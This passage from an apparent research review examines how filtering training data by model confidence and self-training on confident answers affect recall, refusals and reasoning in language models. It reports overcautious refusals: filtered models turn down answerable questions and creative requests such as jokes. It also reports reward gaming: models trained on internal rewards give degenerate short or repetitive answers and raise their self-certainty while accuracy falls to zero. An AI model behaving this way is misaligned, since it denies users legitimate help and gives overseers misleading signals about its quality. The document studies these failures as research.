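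5. In long-tailed data, subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n add up to a substantial share of the total. The most accurate algorithm therefore has to fit all the single examples, including the useless ones.

The theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α² · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

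Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and τ is its expected frequency given that it appears exactly once in the dataset. Feldman considers a dataset of n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

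The theorem applies to any procedure that turns a dataset into a model, including filtering followed by ordinary training. If the filter deletes the only example of a fact, that example adds to the error when the final model gets it wrong. This is likely for facts such as birth dates, since text about other people doesn't reveal them.

Wrong labels weaken the argument, because ignoring an example does less harm as its label becomes less trustworthy. When a subpopulation has many correct examples, it is better to ignore a wrong one. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), adds that it is unclear how well these theoretical settings represent typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, extends the theory, suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new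 combinations of rare features.

### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. Their memorisation score is the difference that a training image makes to its own classification:

mem(i) = P(correct on i | i in the training set) − P(correct on i | i left out)

If networks classify an image correctly 95 percent of the time after training on it, and 20 percent of the time otherwise, the image's score is 0.75. The team estimated the scores by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of the data.

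On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. As a group, the memorised images contributed more to accuracy than a random selection, even though they included mislabelled pictures and meaningless outliers.

The researchers then looked for pairs of images in which one training image strongly affected the classification of a particular test image. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent, and accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.14 to 45.38 percent.

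Some of that steep fall occurred because the team chose the pairs for their influence. The pairs with the strongest influence were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of these showed similar-looking subjects in unrelated photographs.

The experiment selected images by memorisation, not uncertainty. The two should overlap when the scoring model has not trained on the data, because such a model usually misclassifies images with high memorisation scores. But a scoring model that has trained on an image may have memorised it and be confident about it, in which case an uncertainty filter would keep it.

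### Junk text and the capacity for facts

Removing text can also improve recall, because junk uses up a model's limited capacity. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of the training tokens from the biographies they would test and the rest from junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people. With 100 exposures to each tested fact, models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than models that had 100 exposures and no junk.

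These figures strongly support using a filter that can recognise junk. Suppose it removes all the junk and nine tenths of the useful text, so that exposures to each useful fact fall from 1,000 to 100. The model would store slightly more useful knowledge than before, with one eightieth of the training. But the experiment did not test fewer than 100 exposures, so it can't show what happens when a fact drops from 20 exposures to four.

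A perplexity filter would have trouble separating the useful biographies from the junk ones in this experiment, because both have the same format and take their details from the same lists. A scoring model trained on neither group would assign both the same perplexity. A scoring model that had already learned the useful facts could separate them, but the filter would then be keeping facts that were common in the scoring model's own training data.

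The junk also consisted of rare facts. When there were 200,000 tested people, each junk person appeared 0.2 times on average during training, and the models learned almost nothing about them. Removing such text discards facts that the model would not have retained and improves recall of facts that appear more often. A filter on a real corpus could be useful for this reason and still remove too much text about moderately rare entities.

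Junk did no harm when it consisted of biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times. Such text has low perplexity once a model has learned it, so a filter that removes surprising text would keep it. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography, much like a website's name, helped the model tell which text was useful and reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold.

Mohri and colleagues found that large models eventually do best without a filter, which suggests that capacity matters less as models grow. They consider the junk experiment consistent with their finding that a model must be large enough to benefit from unfiltered text. But they measured average loss, which can improve while recall of rare facts gets worse.

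### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have filtered text by perplexity and then tested recall of rare facts. Marion and colleagues and Kim and Baek measured perplexity and performance on general language tasks. Seo and colleagues found that a perplexity filter raised scores for world knowledge, but those scores don't separate rare facts from common ones. Ordinary quizzes may also leave out the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that many questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia set, are about facts with 100 to 100,000 matching documents.

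Researchers could settle the question by inserting invented biographies into an ordinary web corpus, so that each person's facts appear in 1, 4, 20, 100 or 1,000 differently worded documents. They would train the same model separately on the full corpus, a random half and the half with the lowest perplexity. They would need to compare the models after equal numbers of training tokens and after equal numbers of passes over their training data. For each fact, they would record how many of its documents remained in each half and test whether each model could recall it.

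Grouping the facts by their original number of documents would show the filter's overall effect, and regrouping them by the number left after filtering would help separate the causes. If the model trained on filtered text recalled more facts than the one trained on randomly pruned text when the same number of documents remained for each fact, the removal of other text had helped. If the two did equally well, the number of exposures would explain the whole difference.

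The models would need to be fairly large. Chan and colleagues note that models with 163 million parameters can't reliably learn rare facts from natural text, so finding no difference at that size would mean little. The test would also need many questions in each frequency band. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining test used 100 per band. With that many, an accuracy of 25 percent has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, which is as large as the loss estimated from BLOOM-176B's trend. With 2,000 questions per band, the standard error would be about 1 point.

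## Should a model be fine-tuned only on facts it already knows?

Removing unfamiliar facts from fine-tuning data usually makes a model's answers more accurate, and this is the best-tested case for filtering by a model's own uncertainty. Fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to answer, whereas a document deleted from pretraining data may be one of the few that state a rare fact. But strict filters also make models leave out true information and refuse questions they could answer, and the facts a model knows best are not the best ones to train on.

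### How learning unknown facts causes errors

Gekhman and colleagues sorted questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, recalled the answers before fine-tuning. The questions covered simple relations, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

| Category | Result over ten prompts | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is always correct | 24% |
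| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is sometimes correct | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only random samples are ever correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever correct | 36% |

The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so training could change the score only by changing how well the model used what it already knew.

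The model learned the Unknown facts slowly. Its accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, deleting the Unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything, and its accuracy was lower the more Unknown facts the data contained. A linear formula fits the results well:

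accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / N) − 8.3 · (Unknown facts learned / N)

If a tenth of the dataset consists of Unknown facts and the model learns them all, accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of relation that were absent from the training data.

Stopping training early is therefore an alternative to filtering that takes little extra work. It is harder when the training data mixes many tasks, because performance on each task may peak at a different time.

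The team also trained models on one category at a time.

| Training facts | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 |

A model trained only on the facts it knows most reliably scores about three points lower than one trained on MaybeKnown facts. It does worse on questions it can answer only some of the time. With early stopping, training on the unfiltered mixture worked as well as training on the best single category. The study used one model and short answers, so it doesn't show what happens with longer text.

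### Filtering the claims in longer answers

A long answer usually mixes familiar and unfamiliar claims, so developers can remove individual claims and keep the rest. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested this on biographies, plot summaries and medical terms. The researchers took text from Wikipedia or the model's own writing, split it into claims, filtered them, and had another model merge the remaining claims into prose. One filter kept claims that a probe on the model's hidden states predicted to be true, and the other kept claims that a reference document supported.

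The probe tended to remove more claims, and shorter answers tend to be more accurate, so the team controlled for length. For each training text, they cut the versions from every combination of source and filter to the number of claims in the shortest one. Depending on the version, they kept the claims with the highest probe scores, those with the highest document-support scores, or the opening claims of the Wikipedia text. The table shows the resulting biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct.

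| Fine-tuning data | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, filtered by documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

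The drop from 63 claims to about ten occurs in every fine-tuned model, including the one trained on random claims, so the probe can't be the cause. Training on short texts also seems to explain much of the rise in accuracy. Filtering with the probe contributed more to the remaining gain than filtering with the reference documents, even though it left more false claims in the training data. This is probably because training on true but unfamiliar claims teaches a model to make statements it lacks the knowledge to support.

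An answer with 63 claims, 29.6 percent of them supported, contains roughly 19 true claims, while the best fine-tuned model's answers contain about eight. Because the experiment controlled answer length, it can't show how many of the missing claims would have been lost by using a probe without that control. The probe also selected shorter, less detailed claims than the document filter did. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, leaving nothing to train on.

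Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, more directly measured what is lost when claims are removed. They took human-written answers and cut the quarter of claims that Llama-3.1-8B was most uncertain about, judging by its token probabilities. The fine-tuned model's answers became more truthful, but a GPT-4o judge instructed to ignore truthfulness rated them less helpful.

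The uncertainty signal predicts truth only weakly. At the best cut-off, it separated true from false claims with a balanced accuracy of about 62 percent, when guessing would give 50. UNIT, the method proposed in the paper, keeps the uncertain claims and lists them in a warning at the end of the answer. This preserved helpfulness, but the warnings identified false claims only slightly better than chance.

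### A recall test for each claim

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, replaced the confidence score with a test of recall. They used 3,468 prompts with human-written answers and two base models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has six steps:

1. A helper model, GPT-5 mini, splits each answer into claims and exempts those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
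2. The helper writes five differently worded questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The helper judges whether each answer agrees with the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an agreeing answer and at most two get a contradicting one.
6. The helper rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

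If two of the five questions about a claim each get an agreeing answer, two others each get a contradicting answer, and the fifth gets only unrelated ones, the method keeps the claim. It would remove the claim if the fifth question also got a contradicting answer. Requiring two agreeing questions guards against a question that gives away its answer, and allowing some contradictions guards against vague questions with several right answers.

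For Qwen, the rule kept 79.4 percent of the claims that need stored knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. The researchers compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning and with three other methods, FLAME, Evidence Rewrite and UNIT-cut. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had found in *FLAME* that training on new or unfamiliar text can encourage hallucination. Their method replaces human answers to factual questions with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite, a second method from Becker and colleagues, also uses the base model's answers but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNIT-cut is the claim-removal filter that Wu and colleagues tested.

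The table shows the results when Qwen wrote biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. "True" means the person's page supports the claim. The numbers of false claims are calculated from the other columns.

| Training data | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
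| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

FLAME did not help, presumably because the base model's answers include its own mistakes. Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of true claims, but it halved the number of true claims and made the model refuse half of the requests. OLMo's share of true claims also rose, from 37.3 to 47.3 percent, while the number of true claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730 and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

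### How a factuality score can hide lost coverage

FActScore, a standard measure for such tests, is the average share of claims in an answer that are true. Becker and colleagues used a version that counts a refusal as fully correct, so a model that refused every request would score 100. On the biographies, Recall Rewrite raised Qwen's score from 34.1 to 76.4.

The average score s on the 248 biographies that Qwen did write follows from

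(252 · 100 + 248 · s) / 500 = 76.4

which gives s ≈ 52. If refusals counted as zero, the overall score would be 26.0, compared with 33.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. The same results therefore look like a large gain or a clear loss, depending on the value given to a refusal. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the improvement as a more conservative policy for answering.

The effect is clearer when true and false claims are counted separately. On the biographies, Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 false claims and 2,500 true ones. WildHalu, a second test, has questions about 500 subjects in areas such as computing, finance and geography, which Qwen knew better. There the filter removed about 1,300 false claims and 1,900 true ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does considerably more harm than a missing one.

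UNIT-cut reduced coverage far less. It removed about 2,900 false claims from the biographies and only 18 true ones. On WildHalu, it removed nearly 600 false claims, and the number of true ones rose slightly. A mild filter on the model's uncertainty can therefore reduce errors while removing almost no true claims, although Wu and colleagues' results suggest the answers may become less helpful in other ways.

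Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage in accuracy seems to come from the refusals in its training data. When the researchers kept only 100 of them, Qwen refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9 percent of its claims were true. UNIT-cut's share was slightly higher, and it produced about 2,000 more true claims.

### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods above differ in several ways at once. To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets for Qwen. Each set used the same prompts and contained 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which claims remained in the ordinary answers. The table shows the results on the biographies.

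| Known share of training claims that need knowledge | Refusals | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |

This is good evidence that training a model on claims it doesn't know causes some of its errors. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. Training on answers with unknown claims taught the other two to respond even when they didn't recognize a name.

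Almost all the change came between 50 and 100 percent known claims. The original answers fall in that range, since about 79 percent of their claims that need knowledge were already known. The researchers could not hold answer length constant because unknown claims are rarer. Answers averaged 12.6 claims in the set with no known claims and 16.5 in the set with only known claims.

### Refusals and general ability

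Refusing more often is useful only if the model refuses the right questions. UnknownBench tests this with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table gives Qwen's refusal rates after ordinary fine-tuning and after Recall Rewrite. The rates for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Source of the unanswerable questions | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
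|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real questions with made-up words | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The filtered model identified more unanswerable questions in every test, but it also refused about twice as many answerable ones. Overall accuracy rose by about three points in two tests and fell by about two points in the test of false premises.

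The filter lowered Qwen's average score on tests of coding, arithmetic, following instructions and common misconceptions only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9. The score for following instructions fell from 57.5 to 54.3, entirely because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts. Most of these asked for creative writing, such as jokes and poems, which requires little factual knowledge. The helper had replaced the answers to similar requests in the training data, such as "Tell me a funny joke!", with refusals, and the model imitated them. Developers could fix this flaw in the rewriting step without changing how they identify unknown facts.

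### Keeping unknown facts in the training data

If unknown facts do harm only by disturbing older knowledge, developers could keep those facts in the training data and prevent the disturbance. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by teaching Qwen 2.5-1.5B which country each invented place belongs to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

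After the model learned a million realistic names, its recall of the countries of real places fell by 39 percentage points. After it learned a million random identifiers, recall fell by at most 4 points. Training on either dataset rewarded the model equally for giving an answer, so a general habit of guessing doesn't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways. However, they measured only facts the model knew well beforehand, so fine-tuning could still encourage guesses about subjects it doesn't know.

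Their main remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known facts so that it learns the format, save a copy, and then train on all the facts with a penalty for drifting away from the copy's predictions:

loss = (usual loss) + λ · KL(copy ‖ model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predicted distribution is from the copy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows results for 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The last column covers well-known facts that were not in the training data.

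| Training | New facts learned | Recall of other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| All facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All facts, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All facts, only attention layers trained | 1.0% | 93.1% |

With self-distillation, the model still learned nearly all the new facts and avoided most of the damage. When only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, were trained, the model did not learn the new facts, so the effect was much the same as filtering them out. Self-distillation also helped when the training data was 15,000 ordinary instructions. Recall of known facts ended 1.7 points below the best level reached in any run, compared with 7.4 points below for ordinary fine-tuning, and a judge rated the answers slightly higher.

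*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps every example but gives less weight to unfamiliar ones. It asks the model each training question five times and multiplies the example's loss by

w = (5K + 1) / 6

where K is the share of correct answers. A fact the model always recalls has a weight of 1, and one it never recalls has a weight of 1/6. The method also adds an "I don't know" marker after the answer to each question with K = 0. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by Llama 3.2-3B, whether or not the model added the marker.

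| Training | General questions | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples equally | 31.0 | 20.4 | 62.7 |
| Known examples only | 29.5 | 17.2 | 63.9 |
| Weighted, without the marker | 30.5 | 21.1 | 65.9 |
| Weighted, with the marker | 29.8 | 18.5 | 62.6 |

Training only on known examples did the most harm on medical questions, where the model had never recalled the answer to about two thirds of the training questions. Weighting without the marker did better than that filter on all three sets. Adding the marker lowered accuracy but gave users a warning. On medical questions, 91 percent of marked answers were wrong, compared with about 82 percent of all answers. The model also marked 22 percent of its correct answers.

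Entirely replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" reduces coverage more. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with early stopping on data that was half unknown to the model. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 percent, but it answered only 58.7 percent of the questions, so the share of all questions answered correctly fell to about 36 percent.

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, weaken the training signal at individual tokens. Their data include labels for how well-supported each sentence is. At a factual token with support s between 0 and 1, the method adds a penalty proportional to

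(1 − s) · (−log(1 − p))

where p is the model's probability for the token. Halfway support and a probability of 0.9 give a penalty of 1.15, while a probability of 0.5 gives 0.35, so the penalty mainly limits overconfidence. It applies only if the token is the model's top choice and would stay so after the intended reduction in its probability.

PRISM had a higher average score on three factual tests than ordinary fine-tuning for all three base models. Xu and colleagues also tested NOVA, a filter that keeps familiar, high-quality examples. NOVA raised the average for two models but lowered it from 71.5 to 67.2 for Llama 3.1-8B, while PRISM raised it to 72.9. The tests supplied reference passages, so they measure how well a model uses evidence more than what it remembers.

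To add knowledge, Becker and colleagues recommend letting the model look facts up or using continued pretraining, which means further training on general text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning datasets are too small to give a new fact the many exposures it needs. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Yujian Liu and others that teaches relevant facts through continued pretraining, so that those facts are no longer unknown when fine-tuning starts. They didn't compare this method with filtering. Continued pretraining also changes the model's weights, so it could cause the same kind of interference that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

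### Lost knowledge or fewer guesses?

When the filtered model refused to write biographies, the refusals removed guesses and very little knowledge. It declined to describe 252 people. The model fine-tuned on the original answers described 248 of them, but in 224 of those answers fewer than 40 percent of the claims were true, and in only one were at least 70 percent true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer.

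On WildHalu, more of the refusals were mistakes. The filtered model refused to describe 55 subjects, but for eight of them, at least 70 percent of the ordinary model's claims were true. One was Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, for which all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were correct. The filtered model also left out true details when it did answer. For people whom both models described, it gave an average of 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims per biography, compared with 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims from the ordinary model.

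Some of the claims the filter deleted were true, and the base model had them wrong. One training answer correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. Qwen answered 27 percent every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the filter removed the correct figure. Fine-tuning on that one sentence might not have corrected the error, but deleting it removed the possibility.

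Other deletions reflect faults in the test. About 19 percent of the removed claims had no contradicting answers, and nearly 5 percent had at least six agreeing answers out of ten. One was the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but three questions also asked for the city, and the model named the wrong one.

A filter can also weaken knowledge that the model already has. Kaplan and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-1.5B on facts that it sometimes produced in random samples but never gave as its most probable answer in the initial test. Before fine-tuning, it answered about 15 to 17 percent of these questions correctly. This fell to 4 or 5 percent after training only on well-known facts, but only to about 14 percent after training on the mixture with unknown facts. These facts made up only about 5 percent of the test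 data, and the filter protected recall of better-known facts, so its net effect was still positive. But a developer who tests only well-known facts would miss the loss.

Filtering is therefore best justified when fine-tuning is meant to teach a format or style and the model would otherwise invent answers about obscure subjects. Even then, partly known facts should stay in the data. If developers want the model to learn the new facts, those facts have to stay in too, and self-distillation is the better-supported choice.

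## What happens to unusual reasoning when a model trains on its most confident answers?

A model that trains on its most confident answers gives its usual answers more often and its unusual ones less often, even when the unusual ones are correct. Accuracy often rises at first, because the usual answer is right more often than the alternatives. After longer training on large sets of problems, accuracy tends to fall, and the model can stop finding solutions it used to find occasionally. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming problems with known answers.

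### Selecting or rewarding confident answers

In self-training, developers can favour confident answers by keeping only the solutions that end in the model's most common answer or have the highest confidence scores. Researchers call the most common answer the majority answer, even if fewer than half of the solutions reach it.

Developers can also use confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. In majority-vote training, a solution earns 1 if it ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards only self-certainty. For a solution of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this is

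self-certainty = −(1 / (n · V)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢ(j))

where pᵢ(j) is the probability of vocabulary item j at position i. The score measures how far the predictions are from an even spread. With a vocabulary of four tokens, an even spread scores 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

The method can work well. Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 maths problems, without their answers, raised its accuracy on a maths test from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for training on the correct answers. On a programming test, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, while training on the correct maths answers lowered it to 8.5 percent.

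### When the majority answer is wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but a tempting shortcut gives 12. The table shows how often a model takes each route, assuming each route is a single text of 200 tokens.

| Route | Answer | At the start | After selecting the majority answer | After rewarding probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 12 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Usual correct method | 15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
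| Unusual correct method | 15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Twenty other wrong routes | All different | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last column uses a formula from He and colleagues, whose March 2026 review covers reinforcement learning without correct answers. If the reward is the average log-probability per token, the best policy for one round is proportional to

π(y)^(1 + 1/(β · n))

where π(y) is the current probability of solution y and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With n = 200 and β = 0.005, the exponent is 2, so training squares each probability and rescales the results.

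Before training, eight attempts would include a correct answer 94 percent of the time. After majority selection they never would.

The two rules differ when the majority answer is correct. If the shortcut didn't exist, majority selection would keep both correct methods in their original ratio of 5 to 1, because it depends only on the final answer. The probability reward would change the ratio to 25 to 1. Unusual reasoning that leads to a common answer is therefore more likely to survive under majority selection than under the probability reward.

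### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues argue that all internal rewards, meaning rewards computed from the model's own outputs, sharpen the distribution the model starts with. They prove this fully for majority-vote training. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. For a fixed reward, the best policy multiplies the probability of every solution with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If p is the majority answer's share, its new share is

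p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a share of 0.40 would grow to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

Real training moves only part of the way to p* before the model votes again. The theorem therefore needs two assumptions: the majority answer never changes, and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to p*. Let ε = 1 − p be the share of all other answers and α = e^(1/β). An update that covers a fraction η of the distance multiplies ε by

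1 − η · (α − 1)(1 − ε) / (α − (α − 1)ε)

This factor is always between 0 and 1, so ε keeps shrinking. Because η never falls below its minimum, the factor can't approach 1, so ε approaches zero. The model ends up giving only the majority answer, and it reaches that answer by the same routes, in the same proportions, as at the start.

The team checked the assumptions on four problems, with 1,024 samples at each step. The majority answer never changed. On one problem, its share of the samples grew from 6.6 to 99.0 percent in 50 steps, so an answer can displace the others with little initial support.

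For rewards based on probability or entropy, He and colleagues give only a proof sketch, which assumes that each update favours a higher-rewarded solution over a lower-rewarded one. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, because an improbable solution can also have high self-certainty. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that rewarding self-certainty lowers entropy in an idealised model with a separate parameter for every choice. The proof doesn't establish which answer the model will settle on.

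### The rise and fall of accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with the majority-vote reward. On three competition tests, the model at first matched or beat one trained on correct answers. Its accuracy then fell while its agreement with the majority kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five internal rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly all the runs. With the most stable majority-vote settings, training lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data, before performance declined.

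The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with entropy and self-certainty rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level, although a model specialised in maths kept improving. The early gain came mainly from following the required format, and models that had already been instruction-tuned gained little. Words such as "but" and "wait" became less frequent during training. These words often mark a change of direction in an argument, where models tend to be uncertain, so a reward for low entropy discourages them.

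*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme decline, in runs from October 2026. As Qwen3-1.7B trained with Intuitor's reward, its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on the MATH competition problems fell from 73.43 percent to zero. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also fell to zero. In one answer late in training, a model repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already calculated 284/2 = 142.

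A simplified model from the same paper shows how one reward can cause both the rise and the fall. A solution starts with a common, middle or rare branch, and only the middle one is correct. The text that follows is least predictable in the common branch and most predictable in the rare one. Training multiplies the weights of the common, middle and rare branches by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), respectively, where θ grows over time.

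| θ | Common wrong branch | Correct branch | Rare wrong branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

Self-certainty favors the rare branch because its text is so predictable. It can therefore amplify an unusual answer, but it selects for predictable wording rather than sound reasoning.

### When confidence is a good guide

Internal rewards help when the model's early confidence matches correctness. He et al. trained the same base model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 problems, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

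The effect can be better on problems outside the training data. The researchers also trained the model separately on six problems where its most confident solution was mostly wrong, and two of these outside problems still went from wrong to right.

Small datasets are an exception to the eventual decline. Majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but led to a decline with 512 or more. The model even improved on two competition tests after training on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only on the problems in that set. After 600 steps, training on 32 problems had moved the model about half as far from its starting point as training on 512.

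One of their results doesn't fit a strict reading of the theorem, which assumes that training never changes the model's majority answer to a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for school students, without giving it the answers. Its average accuracy reached 68.1 percent, whereas a majority vote among 1,024 samples from the original model scored only 50.8 percent. Accuracy could not have risen so far above the original vote unless some majority answers had changed. Training on one problem can apparently correct the model's answer to another.

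### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is average accuracy, while pass@k at large k shows how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another a tenth of the time. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 across the two problems rises from 0.30 to 0.45, but average pass@16 falls from 0.91 to 0.50. When pass@1 rises and pass@16 falls, the model has become more reliable on some problems but has lost its occasional solutions to others.

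*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@1 and pass@16 after majority-vote training, across 30 combinations of two base models, three training sets and five tests. Pass@1 rose in 28 combinations and pass@16 fell in 24.

The loss is clearest when the smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trains on AIME 2024. On those problems, its pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 16.7 percent, while its pass@16 fell from 32.4 to 16.7 percent. The two scores are equal after training, which means the model solved each problem either in every sample or in none, so extra attempts did not help. On AIME 2025, pass@16 fell from 30.0 to 18.5 percent.

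Pass@k is an imperfect measure of reasoning because it counts a correct answer even if the reasoning is faulty. It is also nearly meaningless for multiple-choice questions at large k, since random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99 percent.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning narrows a model when the reward depends on correct answers. A much-cited 2025 study by Yue and others found that such training raises pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, by making correct solutions more common. It also found that the base model solves as many problems as the trained one, or more, when both get many attempts at each problem. The usual explanation is that training can reinforce only solutions the model samples.

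The opposing evidence comes from longer or differently designed training. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) cites work in which prolonged training partly expanded the set of problems a model could solve. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) trained on hard problems with hints and improved pass@k on AIME problems at every k up to 256. They also cite an account by Yao and others in which early training narrows the model and later exploration can widen it again.

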